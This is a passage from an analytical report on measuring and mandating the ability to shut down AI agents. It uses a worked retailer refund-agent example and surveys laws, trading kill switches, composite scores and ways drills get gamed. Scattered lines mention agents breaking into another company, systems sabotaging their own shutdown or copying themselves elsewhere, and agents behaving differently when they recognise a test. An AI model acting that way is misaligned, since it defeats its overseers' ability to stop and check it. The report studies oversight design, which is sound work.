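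There is some reason to think that companies delay switching systems off to avoid losing revenue, but there is little measurement of this. *Can we just pull the plug?*, from the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on the dangers of advanced AI, argues that companies are reluctant to turn off their sources of revenue and have found excuses to dismiss warning signs. This is a campaigning source, and a company that dismisses a warning may honestly believe that it was minor. OpenAI did shut down work on a whole family of models in July 2026, though only after its agents had broken into another company.

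### Partial stops and rehearsed fallbacks

The conflict is less severe if the retailer can do more than switch the system on or off. Holding suspicious refunds, as described earlier, stops 80% of the wrong ones and lets through 95% of the correct ones. During the fault, this sends 285 refunds an hour to the fallback staff, well within the 400 they can handle. The table compares the options during a four-hour repair, assuming the staff make no mistakes.

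| What the retailer does | Wrong refunds paid | Loss | Longest wait | Total waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the faulty agent on | 1,200 | $60,000 | None | None |
| Holds suspicious refunds for staff | 240 | $12,000 | 30 minutes | About 120 hours |
| Switches the agent off | None | None | 2 hours 50 minutes | About 16,800 hours |

Holding suspicious refunds avoids four-fifths of the financial loss and more than 99% of the waiting. Switching the agent off is still better if an hour's delay costs the retailer less than about 70 cents per customer. A retailer that doesn't know how much a delay costs can hold suspicious refunds first, while staff work out how bad the fault is.

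A short precautionary stop also disrupts little service. If the manager stops the agent for 15 minutes for a false alert, 300 customers are waiting when it restarts, but nobody waits more than 15 minutes and the backlog clears in 30 minutes. If the alert is real and the manager spends those 15 minutes wondering what to do, the retailer loses $3,750. A manager who has seen both figures beforehand has less reason to hesitate.

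The retailer can serve both aims by rehearsing the fallback as part of a stop drill. Staff stop the agent, bring in the forty stand-ins, and record the stop time, the refunds each person completes and how long the backlog takes to clear. A one-hour drill leaves a backlog of 1,000 refunds, and the longest wait is 50 minutes. The Prudential Regulation Authority warns that tests should not create a material risk of disruption, so a retailer whose demand varied might start at a quiet time. But if customers asked for only 300 refunds an hour at 3 a.m., a drill then wouldn't show whether the stand-ins could handle 400.

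Few firms seem to have practised even the first half of this. In a survey of 459 security and compliance professionals by the software company Kiteworks, reported by ITPro, 79% had no tested way to shut down an active AI agent in real time, compared with the 60% Kiteworks had predicted. Leach says several security chiefs told him they found in testing that some AI services couldn't stop at once and had to be isolated in a series of steps. This evidence is second-hand, but it fits what Khan found in agent software.

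However, partial stops work only if the retailer can tell which actions are suspicious and trusts the system that separates them from the rest. If an intruder may have taken control of the agent, holding suspicious refunds won't stop those the intruder has made to look legitimate. The manager then has to switch everything off and has 5 hours 45 minutes to restore it.

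## Do laws and standards set a measurable shutdown requirement?

The retailer's shutdown requirement for its refund agent could be that the manager on duty must be able to stop every payment within ten minutes of the first wrong refund, leave no order half-finished, and prove it with 59 successful unannounced drills in a row. This specifies who must be able to stop what, how quickly, in what safe state, and with what proof. None of the AI laws and guidance described below covers all four in measurable terms, though rules for automated share trading come closer.

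### The European Union's stop button

Article 14(4)(e) of the EU's AI Act applies to "high-risk" systems, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness or screen job applicants. The people who oversee such a system must be able to interrupt it, with a "stop" button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state. The Act does not list refunds as a high-risk use, so the retailer would not have to provide the button.

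The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law postponed the EU's duties for high-risk AI systems. The duties now start on December 2, 2027 for uses such as lending and recruitment, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. A bank that uses AI for lending therefore doesn't have to meet them in December 2026.

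The company that supplies the system must build in a way to stop it. The firm that uses the system must appoint people to oversee it, and must suspend its own use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk. Proof of compliance consists mainly of documents. Perez explains that the supplier must assess the oversight measures in its technical documentation and describe them in its instructions to the user firm. The Act doesn't define a safe state or give any public authority the power to operate the stop itself.

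Article 14 of the EU AI Act sets no time limit for shutting a system down. It requires oversight to suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting, so a regulator could object to a stop button that took an hour to work, but could not cite a specific limit. Time limits elsewhere in the Act are in days. A national authority can give a company up to 15 working days to correct, withdraw or recall a system that breaks the rules. Companies have up to 15 days to report a serious incident, ten if somebody has died, and two if the incident is widespread or disrupts critical infrastructure.

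### Voluntary guidance

The AI Risk Management Framework (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is voluntary but applies to any AI system, including the refund agent. Its item MANAGE 2.4 calls for working mechanisms, and people responsible for them, to override or deactivate a system whose performance or results don't match its intended use. An agent that issues double refunds would meet that description, even though the error endangers nobody. But MANAGE 2.4 doesn't specify a time limit for shutdown or a safe state, so a firm can claim to follow it even if its switch takes a day to stop the agent.

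In Britain, the NCSC's guidance from May and August 2026, described earlier, is more specific about who should be able to stop an agent and what the stop should cover. Press reports on the two documents don't mention a time limit or a required test.

Perez notes that Microsoft's internal Responsible AI Standard (2022) has developers describe how they would return to an earlier version of a system or turn off features, and how long each change would take to reach every endpoint. That time covers propagation but not detection or decision, which make up most of the refund agent's stop time.

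### Seven binding requirements out of forty

Perez surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found binding stopping requirements in seven. A requirement counts if it lets a public authority order a halt, obliges a company to carry one out, or obliges a company to build in the means to do so.

| Instrument | What it requires | What stops |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A built-in stop for high-risk systems; firms suspend risky use | The running system |
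| Vietnam's Law on AI | After a serious incident, developers and providers fix, suspend or recall the system; state agencies can also order a suspension | The running system |
| Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | Companies comply if a central agency demands an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people | The running system |
| Korea's Framework Act on AI | Operators obey a minister's order to end a breach of their safety duties | The service, if that is what ending the breach requires |
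| China's rules on generative AI | Providers stop producing illegal content; regulators can suspend the service | The service |
| China's rules on human-like AI | A provider that finds a major security threat limits or stops the service and keeps the records | The service |
| California's AI Transparency Act | A provider cancels a customer's licence within 96 hours if the customer has removed the system's ability to label its output | One customer's use |

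The shortest deadline for a stop that Perez describes is the 96 hours in the last row, which applies to missing labels. The retailer would lose $1.44 million if it took that long to stop its faulty refund agent. In Korea, a central agency can demand an emergency shutdown, but the government can only recommend that companies build the means to carry one out.

The ratio of seven to forty depends on how Perez counted. Thirteen of the forty are American state laws on companion chatbots, all of which address users in distress. Counting them as one would change the ratio to seven out of 28. Another 12 are international agreements, technical standards and company policies, most of which are not binding. Perez excludes laws on older activities that now involve AI, such as trading rules that would apply to an AI agent that trades shares.

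Perez lists six places where someone could halt an agent: the model, the agent's connections to its tools, the server that runs the agent's program, the servers that run the model, the processors, and the power supply. Different companies often control these places. No law surveyed provides for halting several of them together, gives an order in which to stop them, or requires anyone to confirm that the whole system has stopped.

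The laws also rely heavily on the regulated companies to say when a stop is needed. Under the AI Act, a firm must suspend a system that may present a risk even when used as instructed. But the supplier writes the instructions, and the firm usually can't inspect the model. For example, a customer who had been refunded twice could report it, but almost none of these laws would make the report grounds for a halt. Perez contrasts this with escalators, which anyone present may stop.

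AI companies' safety policies don't fill these gaps. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI commit in their policies to delay or withhold a model's development or release under certain conditions. Perez finds no commitment in any of the three policies to include a mechanism for interrupting a model that is already running.

### What trading rules require

Financial regulators have required controls on automated trading for more than a decade. The SEC, the American regulator that investigated Knight Capital, adopted Rule 15c3-5 in 2010 for brokers with direct access to markets. The EU regulation RTS 6, which has applied since 2018, covers investment firms that trade by algorithm. The table compares the two rules on four questions.

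| Question | RTS 6 (EU) | Rule 15c3-5 (US) |
|---|---|---|
| Who must be able to stop what? | The firm must be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders in every market | The broker must be able to block orders that exceed preset financial limits or appear to be mistakes |
| Within what time? | Alerts within five seconds of the event; cancellation "immediately" | Before the order reaches the market |
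| In what safe state? | A shutdown must not create disorderly trading | Orders beyond the limits never go out |
| With what proof? | A self-assessment every year, including stress tests | A review every year, with a certificate from the chief executive |

RTS 6 calls its cancellation power a "kill functionality". Compliance staff must always have access to it or be able to reach someone who does. The firm must also know which algorithm and which trader or client is behind each order, so that it can cancel one algorithm's orders without cancelling the rest. An AI provider would struggle to meet an equivalent rule if, like Anthropic, it couldn't reliably link a business customer's requests to a single agent session.

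The stress tests are also worth copying. Firms must check that their systems and controls can handle twice the highest message volume of the previous six months. If the retailer's busiest hour in that period brought 1,800 refund requests, an equivalent test would stop the agent while it handled 3,600 an hour.

Rule 15c3-5 relies on limits that act before any harm is done, without waiting for a person to detect a problem or decide what to do. It doesn't mention a kill switch. The retailer's closest equivalent to these limits is a payment processor that rejects any refund above $200 or any second refund for the same order.

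The American rule also shows that a legal duty achieves little if nobody tests the control. The rule already applied to Knight Capital in 2012, when the firm's financial limit could not stop its trading. The SEC found that Knight had broken the rule and fined it $12 million, far less than the firm had already lost. A realistic test would have exposed the problem, which a firm might miss if it only had to sign a certificate.

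Testing once a year is also infrequent. If software updates break a switch once every two years on average, and staff check it only at the annual test, the switch will fail about a fifth of the times somebody needs it.

Trading firms have an easier task than most firms that use agents because their orders pass through a limited number of markets in standard formats, and European markets must also have their own kill functions. An AI agent may act through email, payment systems and customer records, some of which have no equivalent of cancelling an order. Even in trading, the kill function cancels only unfilled orders, so completed trades remain, as Knight's did.

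### American proposals

American lawmakers have proposed several laws that deal directly with shutdown. Governor Newsom vetoed an early one, California's SB 1047, in 2024. It would have required developers of certain powerful models to be able to shut down a model, its training and every derivative they controlled, and to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. Jackson (2025) recalls in *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms'* that much of Silicon Valley opposed the bill and called its requirements technically infeasible.

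The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in the US House of Representatives on July 23, 2026, is the most detailed of the newer proposals. According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, it would cover systems that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop and earn at least $500 million a year, so it would apply to some model providers but not to a retailer. Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) reports proposed fines of up to $2 million a day, or $20 million for disobeying an emergency order.

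California returned to the idea in September 2026, when Newsom's executive order asked experts to consider a kill switch whose effectiveness an independent organisation would verify "on an ongoing basis" (Random Lengths News, *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”*, 2026). The experts' recommendations followed in November. The table compares them with the House bill, drawing on Anadolu Agency, UA.News and Al Bayan.

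| Question | AI Kill Switch Act | California's recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Who must be able to stop what? | Developers must be able to refuse new requests, block users, cut computing power, disable single abilities or shut down the model | Developers must be able to halt training, disable agents and limit access |
| What would justify a government order? | For example, a system sabotages its own shutdown, or unintended behaviour kills at least ten people or does $100 million of damage | Compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control |
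| Within what time? | "As soon as practicable" | The order takes effect at once, even while a court reviews it |
| In what safe state? | The developer keeps the model and its records, and may have to move services to a backup or an earlier version | The state uses the least restrictive measure that removes the threat |
| With what proof? | The developer confirms the stop; officials can audit and inspect | Independent organisations test the shutdown periodically |

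Neither proposal sets a maximum stop time. Even if an order takes legal effect immediately, the model could take hours to stop. The wording "as soon as practicable" could also favour a developer that never built a fast switch. If its switch takes six hours, it can argue that this was the best it could do. The fine for disobeying an emergency order works out at about $14,000 a minute, but the developer would owe it only if that argument failed. The bill tells the Homeland Security secretary to write detailed rules, which could add a time limit.

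A government order would also come late in an incident. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the state's power would apply when a company refuses to act. The state would first have to learn of the danger and give the company a chance to respond. The recommendations would shorten the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, or 24 hours for an imminent catastrophe. Most of the intrusion into Hugging Face would still have fit within a 48-hour reporting window.

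California's main advance would be to have independent organisations check that an advanced model can't resist shutdown or copy parts of itself to other servers. This comes closer to a stop drill than anything in the AI Act. The organisations' independence may be hard to maintain. According to CalMatters, a staff member at METR, which evaluates models for AI companies, told a state hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies. The experts suggest that the state consider assigning the evaluations itself.

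None of this is law as of December 2026. The AI Kill Switch Act went to a House subcommittee, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it if it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January. A simpler Senate bill, Republican John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act, would require a kill switch but leave its use to the developer. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Kennedy tried to fast-track it in September, but Senator Rand Paul objected.

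California's incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Independent testing would take longer to start, because the state has until May 1, 2027 just to publish its criteria for testing organisations, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*.

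### The dispute over mandatory shutdown

A law can require developers to be able to stop their models, and it can let the government order them to do so. Kennedy's bill includes only the first requirement, while the House bill and California's recommendations include both provisions. Many of the objections apply mainly to government orders.

Ted Lieu, the Democrat who introduced the House bill, argues that AI companies have no legal duty to maintain a way to shut down their systems, even as those systems start to move money and control transport. Nairametrics' *AI Kill Switch* (2026) quotes his Republican co-sponsor, Nathaniel Moran, as saying that AI should keep advancing but people must keep the ability to control it. Perez's incident study only weakly supports requiring a shutdown capability, because most of the agentic systems that lacked a technical means of stopping were vehicles or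 robots, which these bills don't target.

Critics doubt that a switch would work in the emergencies it is meant for. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, told Reason that the government was "very unlikely" to be able to use such a law to solve cyber intrusions immediately. One reason, as California's experts admit, is that copies of an AI system may be on other people's machines. Perez gives the example of Conficker, a computer worm that began to spread in 2008. Containing it required antivirus companies, internet registries and service providers, all of which were volunteers and could leave at any time.

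To deal with copies, some researchers propose building the shutdown control into processors, which would stop unless a manufacturer or regulator regularly renewed their permission to run. A hidden copy would then halt when its processors' permission expired. But a fault in the renewal service could also halt legitimate systems, and whoever ran the service would have great power over everyone else's computers.

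Paul objected in the Senate on grounds of disruption, asking whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. The House bill limits this risk by covering only very large systems and letting officials start with milder measures. But stopping one large model can still affect thousands of firms. Switching to a backup or earlier version, as proposed, would help only if somebody had kept it working. European financial regulators already address this problem under DORA.

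The government could also misuse shutdown power. Thierer thinks it is "far more likely to be used in the wrong ways" than to solve the intended problem. The unpublished Fable 5 order shows why outsiders might worry. The government used export controls to issue it, so the lack of a dedicated shutdown law doesn't prevent such orders. A law with stated triggers and court review could therefore make government stops easier to challenge. California's proposal allows such challenges but keeps the order in force while the court decides, so a mistaken shutdown could still cause damage before the ruling.

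Attackers can also exploit a shutdown mechanism. Perez warns that an attacker could take over a system that obeys anyone who plausibly claims authority. Somebody who sent the retailer's processor a forged stop order could hold up 1,200 refunds an hour without breaking into the agent. The processor could phone the manager to check, but if that took two minutes, each genuine stop during the fault would cost another $500. Even a short check might be too slow for a system whose mistakes can kill people.

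Thierer's last objection is that a legal minimum can become a "false baseline of safety" that companies meet but don't try to exceed. This is most likely if the law sets one figure for everyone. Lawmakers could instead require each developer to set its own time limit for shutdown, test whether it can meet that limit and publish the results, much as British financial firms set their own impact tolerances. Customers could then compare developers, provided the law defined when timing starts and stops.

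## Can autonomy, stop time and service loss be combined into one score?

If firms had to publish their shutdown tests, a bank with 300 AI agents would have to report the autonomy, stop time and service loss of each one, which is at least 900 figures. Its board would find one score per agent easier to use. The board could set a maximum score, see which agents exceeded it and check whether scores were rising. A regulator could use the scores to compare banks.

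The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, lists similar advantages and adds that an index can promote accountability. The Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, already uses an index to score how important each of the biggest banks is to the world's financial system. The banks supply the data, which national authorities check, and the scores determine how much extra capital the most important banks need to absorb losses.

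Researchers have also begun to build combined scores for AI agents. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026) scores an agent's initiative and its control over decisions from 0 to 1, then combines the two scores. *Recursive Governance* (2026) uses a 1–5 rating for autonomy and a 1–10 rating for potential harm in one risk model. Ratings like these are ranks, so they don't show how far apart two agents are. *EmbodiedGovBench* (2026), a set of tests for robots, has an accountability score that combines the time an override takes with measures such as the completeness of the robot's records.

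### Two systems, two rankings

Suppose two systems, A and B, are scored from 0 to 1 on each measure, where higher is worse. The last two columns combine the scores with different weights.

| System | Autonomy | Stop time | Service loss | Equal weights | Weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.58 |

A is worse than B if autonomy, stop time and service loss have equal weights, but B is worse if stop time counts three times as much as each of the other two. When the other two have equal weights, the ranking changes once stop time gets more than about 43% of the total weight.

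Neither set of weights is a mistake. The OECD says that weights are "essentially value judgements" whatever method produces them, and that equal weights are also a choice. It tried several weighting methods on an index of technological achievement in 23 countries. South Korea ranked second with one set of weights and fifth with another, and Norway's rank ranged from fifth to sixteenth.

The ranking also depends on the scale used for stop time. Suppose A stops in 4 minutes, B in 28 and the slowest system in the comparison in 40. If each system's stop-time score is its stop time divided by the slowest system's, A gets 0.1 and B gets 0.7. Adding a system that takes 400 minutes lowers those scores to 0.01 and 0.07. With the weights that favour stop time, A's combined score is now 0.35 and B's is 0.20, so A is worse again, although neither system has changed. A fixed scale would avoid this, but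 somebody would have to choose its end points.

### What a combined score assumes

The weights in a weighted sum determine how much of one measure makes up for a given amount of another, though people tend to think of them as measures of importance. With equal weights, a change of 0.1 in autonomy offsets a change of 0.1 in stop time, which is four minutes on the original scale. A firm whose system became four minutes slower to stop could restore its score by having staff check another 10% of refunds. The OECD illustrates the problem with two countries, one scoring 21, 1, 1 and 1 on four indicators and the other scoring 6 on all four. Both average 6, though conditions in them are very different.

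A geometric mean, which multiplies the scores and takes a root, limits this kind of compensation. The two countries would get 2.14 and 6. Bousetouane (2026), in *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith*, uses one in an index of whether an agent is ready for release. The index combines scores out of 100 for the agent's behaviour in tests, the information and instructions it works with, its compliance with rules and the firm's control over it. An agent with three scores of 90 and one of 10 would have an ordinary average of 70 but a geometric mean of 52. Some defects, such as a critical safety failure, also cap the total below the level needed for release. Bousetouane reports that the index separated riskier set-ups from safer ones in healthcare and finance, but he is affiliated with the company behind the index and tested it with that company's software.

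A single low score pulls a geometric mean down sharply, which helps only if low scores are bad. For A and B, high scores are bad. A's fast stop lowers its geometric mean to 0.42, compared with B's 0.47, so A looks safer. If the firm subtracts every score from 1 before taking the mean, so that higher is better, A gets 0.26 and B gets 0.47, and B looks safer.

A firm could instead use only the worst score. In *The Controllability Trap*, Sahoo (2026) proposes this for military AI agents, taking the lowest of six measures of human control. For A and B the worst scores are 0.9 and 0.7, and A's stop time could worsen from 0.1 to 0.9 without changing A's result. In Sahoo's invented drone mission, two of the six measures fall to 0.58 and 0.67, giving a combined score of 0.58. Sahoo argues that this score reflects their compound effect, but it would be the same if only the first measure had fallen.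 Sahoo also sets a separate alert limit for each measure, so commanders would still see the individual figures.

The most serious objection to adding the scores is that the value of a faster stop depends on how autonomous the system is. Adding them is valid only if the trade-off between two measures stays the same whatever the values of the others. The OECD calls this condition preference independence and gives pollution as a counterexample, because laboratory experiments found that several acidifying pollutants together harm plants far more than the sum of their separate effects.

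The harm from a slow stop also depends on how autonomous the system is. During the refund agent's fault, each extra minute costs $250 if nobody checks the refunds, but $25 if clerks check them all and catch 90% of the wrong ones. Saving a minute is worth ten times as much to the retailer without checks, so no single weight for stop time suits both retailers. Multiplying the factors fits this better than a weighted sum. *Defining AI Agents*, for instance, defines risk as the probability that an agent breaks a rule multiplied by the expected severity.

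### Two conditions instead of one score

A firm can avoid choosing weights by reporting the three measures separately and requiring each system to meet two conditions:

- The harm done before the stop takes full effect stays within a limit the firm has set.
- The service lost while the system is off stays within the firm's impact tolerance.

Stop time and service loss need separate limits rather than a combined score, because a good result on one can't make up for a bad result on the other. Autonomy doesn't need its own limit, because it matters here through the harm it allows.

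The refund agent's usual fault makes a quarter of its refunds wrong, and the retailer's limit is $2,500 per incident. Suppose clerks catch 90% of the wrong refunds they check.

| Refunds that nobody checks | Loss per minute | Longest stop time within the limit | Loss with a 22-minute stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $25 | 100 minutes | $550 |
| 50% | $137.50 | 18 minutes | $3,025 |
| 100% | $250 | 10 minutes | $5,500 |

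The agent without clerks therefore fails the first condition. To meet it, the retailer can cut the stop time to ten minutes or have clerks check at least 61% of refunds, which would take seven clerks. Fewer might be enough, since clerks who keep finding wrong refunds would probably raise the alarm sooner.

The result also depends on the fault. If every refund were wrong, the loss would be $1,000 a minute and the retailer would have two and a half minutes to stop the agent. Getting the command to the agent and letting it finish its batch take four minutes, so the retailer would be too late even if it detected the fault instantly. It would need a control that acts before the money leaves, such as a short hold on every payment.

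The retailer should therefore state which fault it has assumed, and choose one that is severe but plausible, as British regulators ask banks to do. It should also state how often the loss must stay within the limit. Of the automatic triggers described earlier, the one that needs six flags keeps the loss within $2,500 for 94% of faults, and the one that needs five does so for 99.5%. If the retailer requires 95%, only the five-flag trigger passes, and it causes more than one false stop a day.

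The second condition's limit is four hours, the longest wait the retailer tolerates. The agent passes if it is off for four hours, but fails if checks after the repair extend the stop to six hours, because the longest wait is then 4 hours 10 minutes.

Systems A and B look different if both are refund agents with the same fault, limits and volume of refunds. An autonomy score of 0.9 means 90% of refunds go unchecked, and a service loss score of 0.8 means the longest wait is eight hours on a ten-hour scale.

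| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Stop time | 4 minutes | 28 minutes |
| Loss before the stop takes full effect | $910 | $3,850 |
| Loss as a share of the $2,500 limit | 36% | 154% |
| Longest wait | 8 hours | 3 hours |
| Wait as a share of the four-hour tolerance | 200% | 75% |

Each system fails one condition. A needs a better fallback, while B needs a faster stop or more checking. Scores of 0.60 and 0.50 don't show either fault. The two percentages also have most of the advantages of an index, because a board can compare them across systems, track them over time and treat anything above 100% as a failure.

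The limits are value judgements too, and a different retailer might choose $10,000. But directors can more easily discuss whether the firm can afford to lose $2,500 than whether a score of 0.6 is acceptable. The OECD accepts indices with disputed weights if their builders explain the method openly. Such an index could still help a bank decide which of its 300 agents to test first, because a poor ranking would only delay a test.

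### How targets distort the figures

Once a manager's bonus or a firm's licence depends on a measure, people have a reason to improve the figure without improving the system. The retailer could do this in at least three ways.

It could define "stopped" narrowly, by starting the timing only when the manager gives the command. The recorded loss would then be $1,000, which is within the limit, but the real loss would still be $5,500.

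It could make the drill easy by announcing it in advance or by holding it only during weekday office hours, which cover 40 of the 168 hours the agent runs each week.

It could also reduce approvals to a formality. Suppose its target is for clerks to approve every refund, but it cuts the number of clerks from ten to three, leaving each with nine seconds per refund. Recorded autonomy is still zero, but the clerks can't read most of what they approve. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) warns that the share of actions sent to people can be too high as well as too low, because constant requests exhaust their attention.

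There is evidence of such distortion in banking. The Basel Committee calculates banks' scores from year-end data, and FX Markets' *Basel Committee prepares crackdown on bank ‘window dressing’* reports that the committee's researchers found banks made sizeable changes to their positions around that date. The researchers attributed about half of the year-end contractions they observed to window dressing, meaning temporary changes that make a bank look less important to the financial system.

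According to Finadium, the committee consulted on replacing year-end figures with averages over the year. Three industry groups, GFMA, IIF and ISDA, replied that the research did not justify changing the wider set of indicators. The committee's 2025 assessment still used year-end figures. A retailer could similarly make its fallback look stronger than it is by training forty stand-ins for the annual test and reassigning them the following week, leaving what Shelby calls a fictional fallback.

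Bank stress tests, which estimate how much banks would lose in a hypothetical recession, suggest that firms assessing themselves may also adjust their models to get better results. Niepmann and Stebunovs (2018), in *Modeling Your Stress Away*, compared European banks' projected loan losses in the 2014 and 2016 tests, when banks ran their own models. They estimated how much the new scenario would have raised each bank's losses if its models had stayed the same. The banks facing the largest increases made the model changes that reduced projected losses most. Some changes may have improved the models, but that alone would not explain this pattern.

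### Making drills harder to game

The retailer can prevent disputes over timing by writing down, before any drill, which events start and end the measurement. For example, it could start at the first planted wrong refund and end at the last effect that appears in outside records.

An outside verifier can then choose the day and the fault, and read those records directly. *How EU banks modelled their stress away in the 2016 EBA tests* (Niepmann and Stebunovs) contrasts the European method with the American one, in which the Federal Reserve makes the projections itself, using the same model parameters for every bank. That leaves a bank less room to adjust its own result, but the findings don't show that the American projections are more accurate. California's proposal for independent shutdown tests would apply the same idea to AI developers.

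A verifier needs only a few drills to expose a large exaggeration. Suppose the retailer claims that nine stops in ten finish within ten minutes, and three of the verifier's six drills take longer. If the claim were true, six drills would include three or more late stops less than 2% of the time. Proving that a stop is highly reliable takes far more drills, as calculated earlier.

Regulators disagree about how much firms should know in advance. The Federal Reserve (2025) proposed publishing its stress-test models for comment, along with changes to how it designs scenarios, to make the tests more transparent and accountable. Barr (2025), one of its governors, dissented in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*. He predicted that banks would move into assets whose risks the models underestimated, buy temporary protection against the test's scenario, and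 neglect their own risk management.

Nobody has yet measured whether he is right. In February 2026, the Federal Reserve (2026) adopted scenarios much like those it had proposed the previous October, but kept existing capital requirements until 2027 so that it could consider comments on the models. Barr (2026), in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*, objected to keeping the requirements too, because they would no longer reflect banks' current risks.

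The retailer's verifier can publish the definitions, the limits and the general types of fault, while keeping the date and the exact fault secret. The retailer then knows how it will be judged but can't rehearse its response to that exact fault. It should also keep running its own drills, using faults from its near misses. Otherwise it may prepare only for the types of fault the verifier has published, much as Barr fears that banks will manage only the risks in the official models.

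Surprise drills inconvenience real customers, so somebody senior has to know about each one and be able to call it off.

The agent may also behave differently if it recognises a test. Sahoo suggests "control probes", small, harmless corrections that an agent can't tell apart from routine commands. For example, the retailer could tell its agent to delay a particular refund, then check whether it did. Sahoo has not tested the idea. Like a cooperative stop, a probe would show only whether the agent obeys.

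### A specimen record

The record below is an illustration, not an existing standard. It describes the refund agent without clerks, using the invented figures from earlier examples. In the example, most of these figures come from logs and drills. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) similarly recommends estimating scores from a system's records where they exist instead of assigning them by inspection. The paper also warns against evaluating an agent by a single task score, because an agent with the right abilities may still use them at the wrong time or exceed its mandate.

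The retailer should date each figure and note the versions of the model, the instructions and the payment software. It should repeat the affected tests whenever any of the three changes. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* recommends monitoring autonomy while a system runs, because autonomy can drift as tasks and surroundings change.

| Measure | Unit | Refund agent | How the retailer obtains it | How often |
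|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Share of refunds that nobody checks | 100% | Compares payments with clerks' decisions; if there are clerks, plants errors to see whether they read the refunds | Weekly |
| Loss rate in the chosen fault | Dollars per minute | $250 | Multiplies current refund volume by average size, assuming a quarter are wrong | Monthly |
| Stop time | Minutes, by part and in total | 12 + 6 + 1 + 3 = 22 | Runs an unannounced drill and times it from outside records | Monthly; an outside verifier runs every second drill |
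| Failed stops | Failures out of drills | Forced: 0 of 60; cooperative: 3 of 60 | Stops a test program and the working agent, then counts later payments | Weekly |
| Loss before the stop takes full effect | Dollars, against a limit of $2,500 | $5,500: fails | Multiplies the loss rate by the stop time | After every drill |
| False stops | Stops per month | 0; no automatic trigger | Reviews the cause of every stop | Monthly |
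| Fallback output | Refunds per hour | 400, after 30 minutes | Has the stand-ins handle real refunds for an hour at a busy time | Quarterly |
| Longest wait | Hours, against a tolerance of four | Four-hour stop: 2 h 50 min, passes; six-hour stop: 4 h 10 min, fails | Calculates the backlog from the fallback's measured output | Quarterly |
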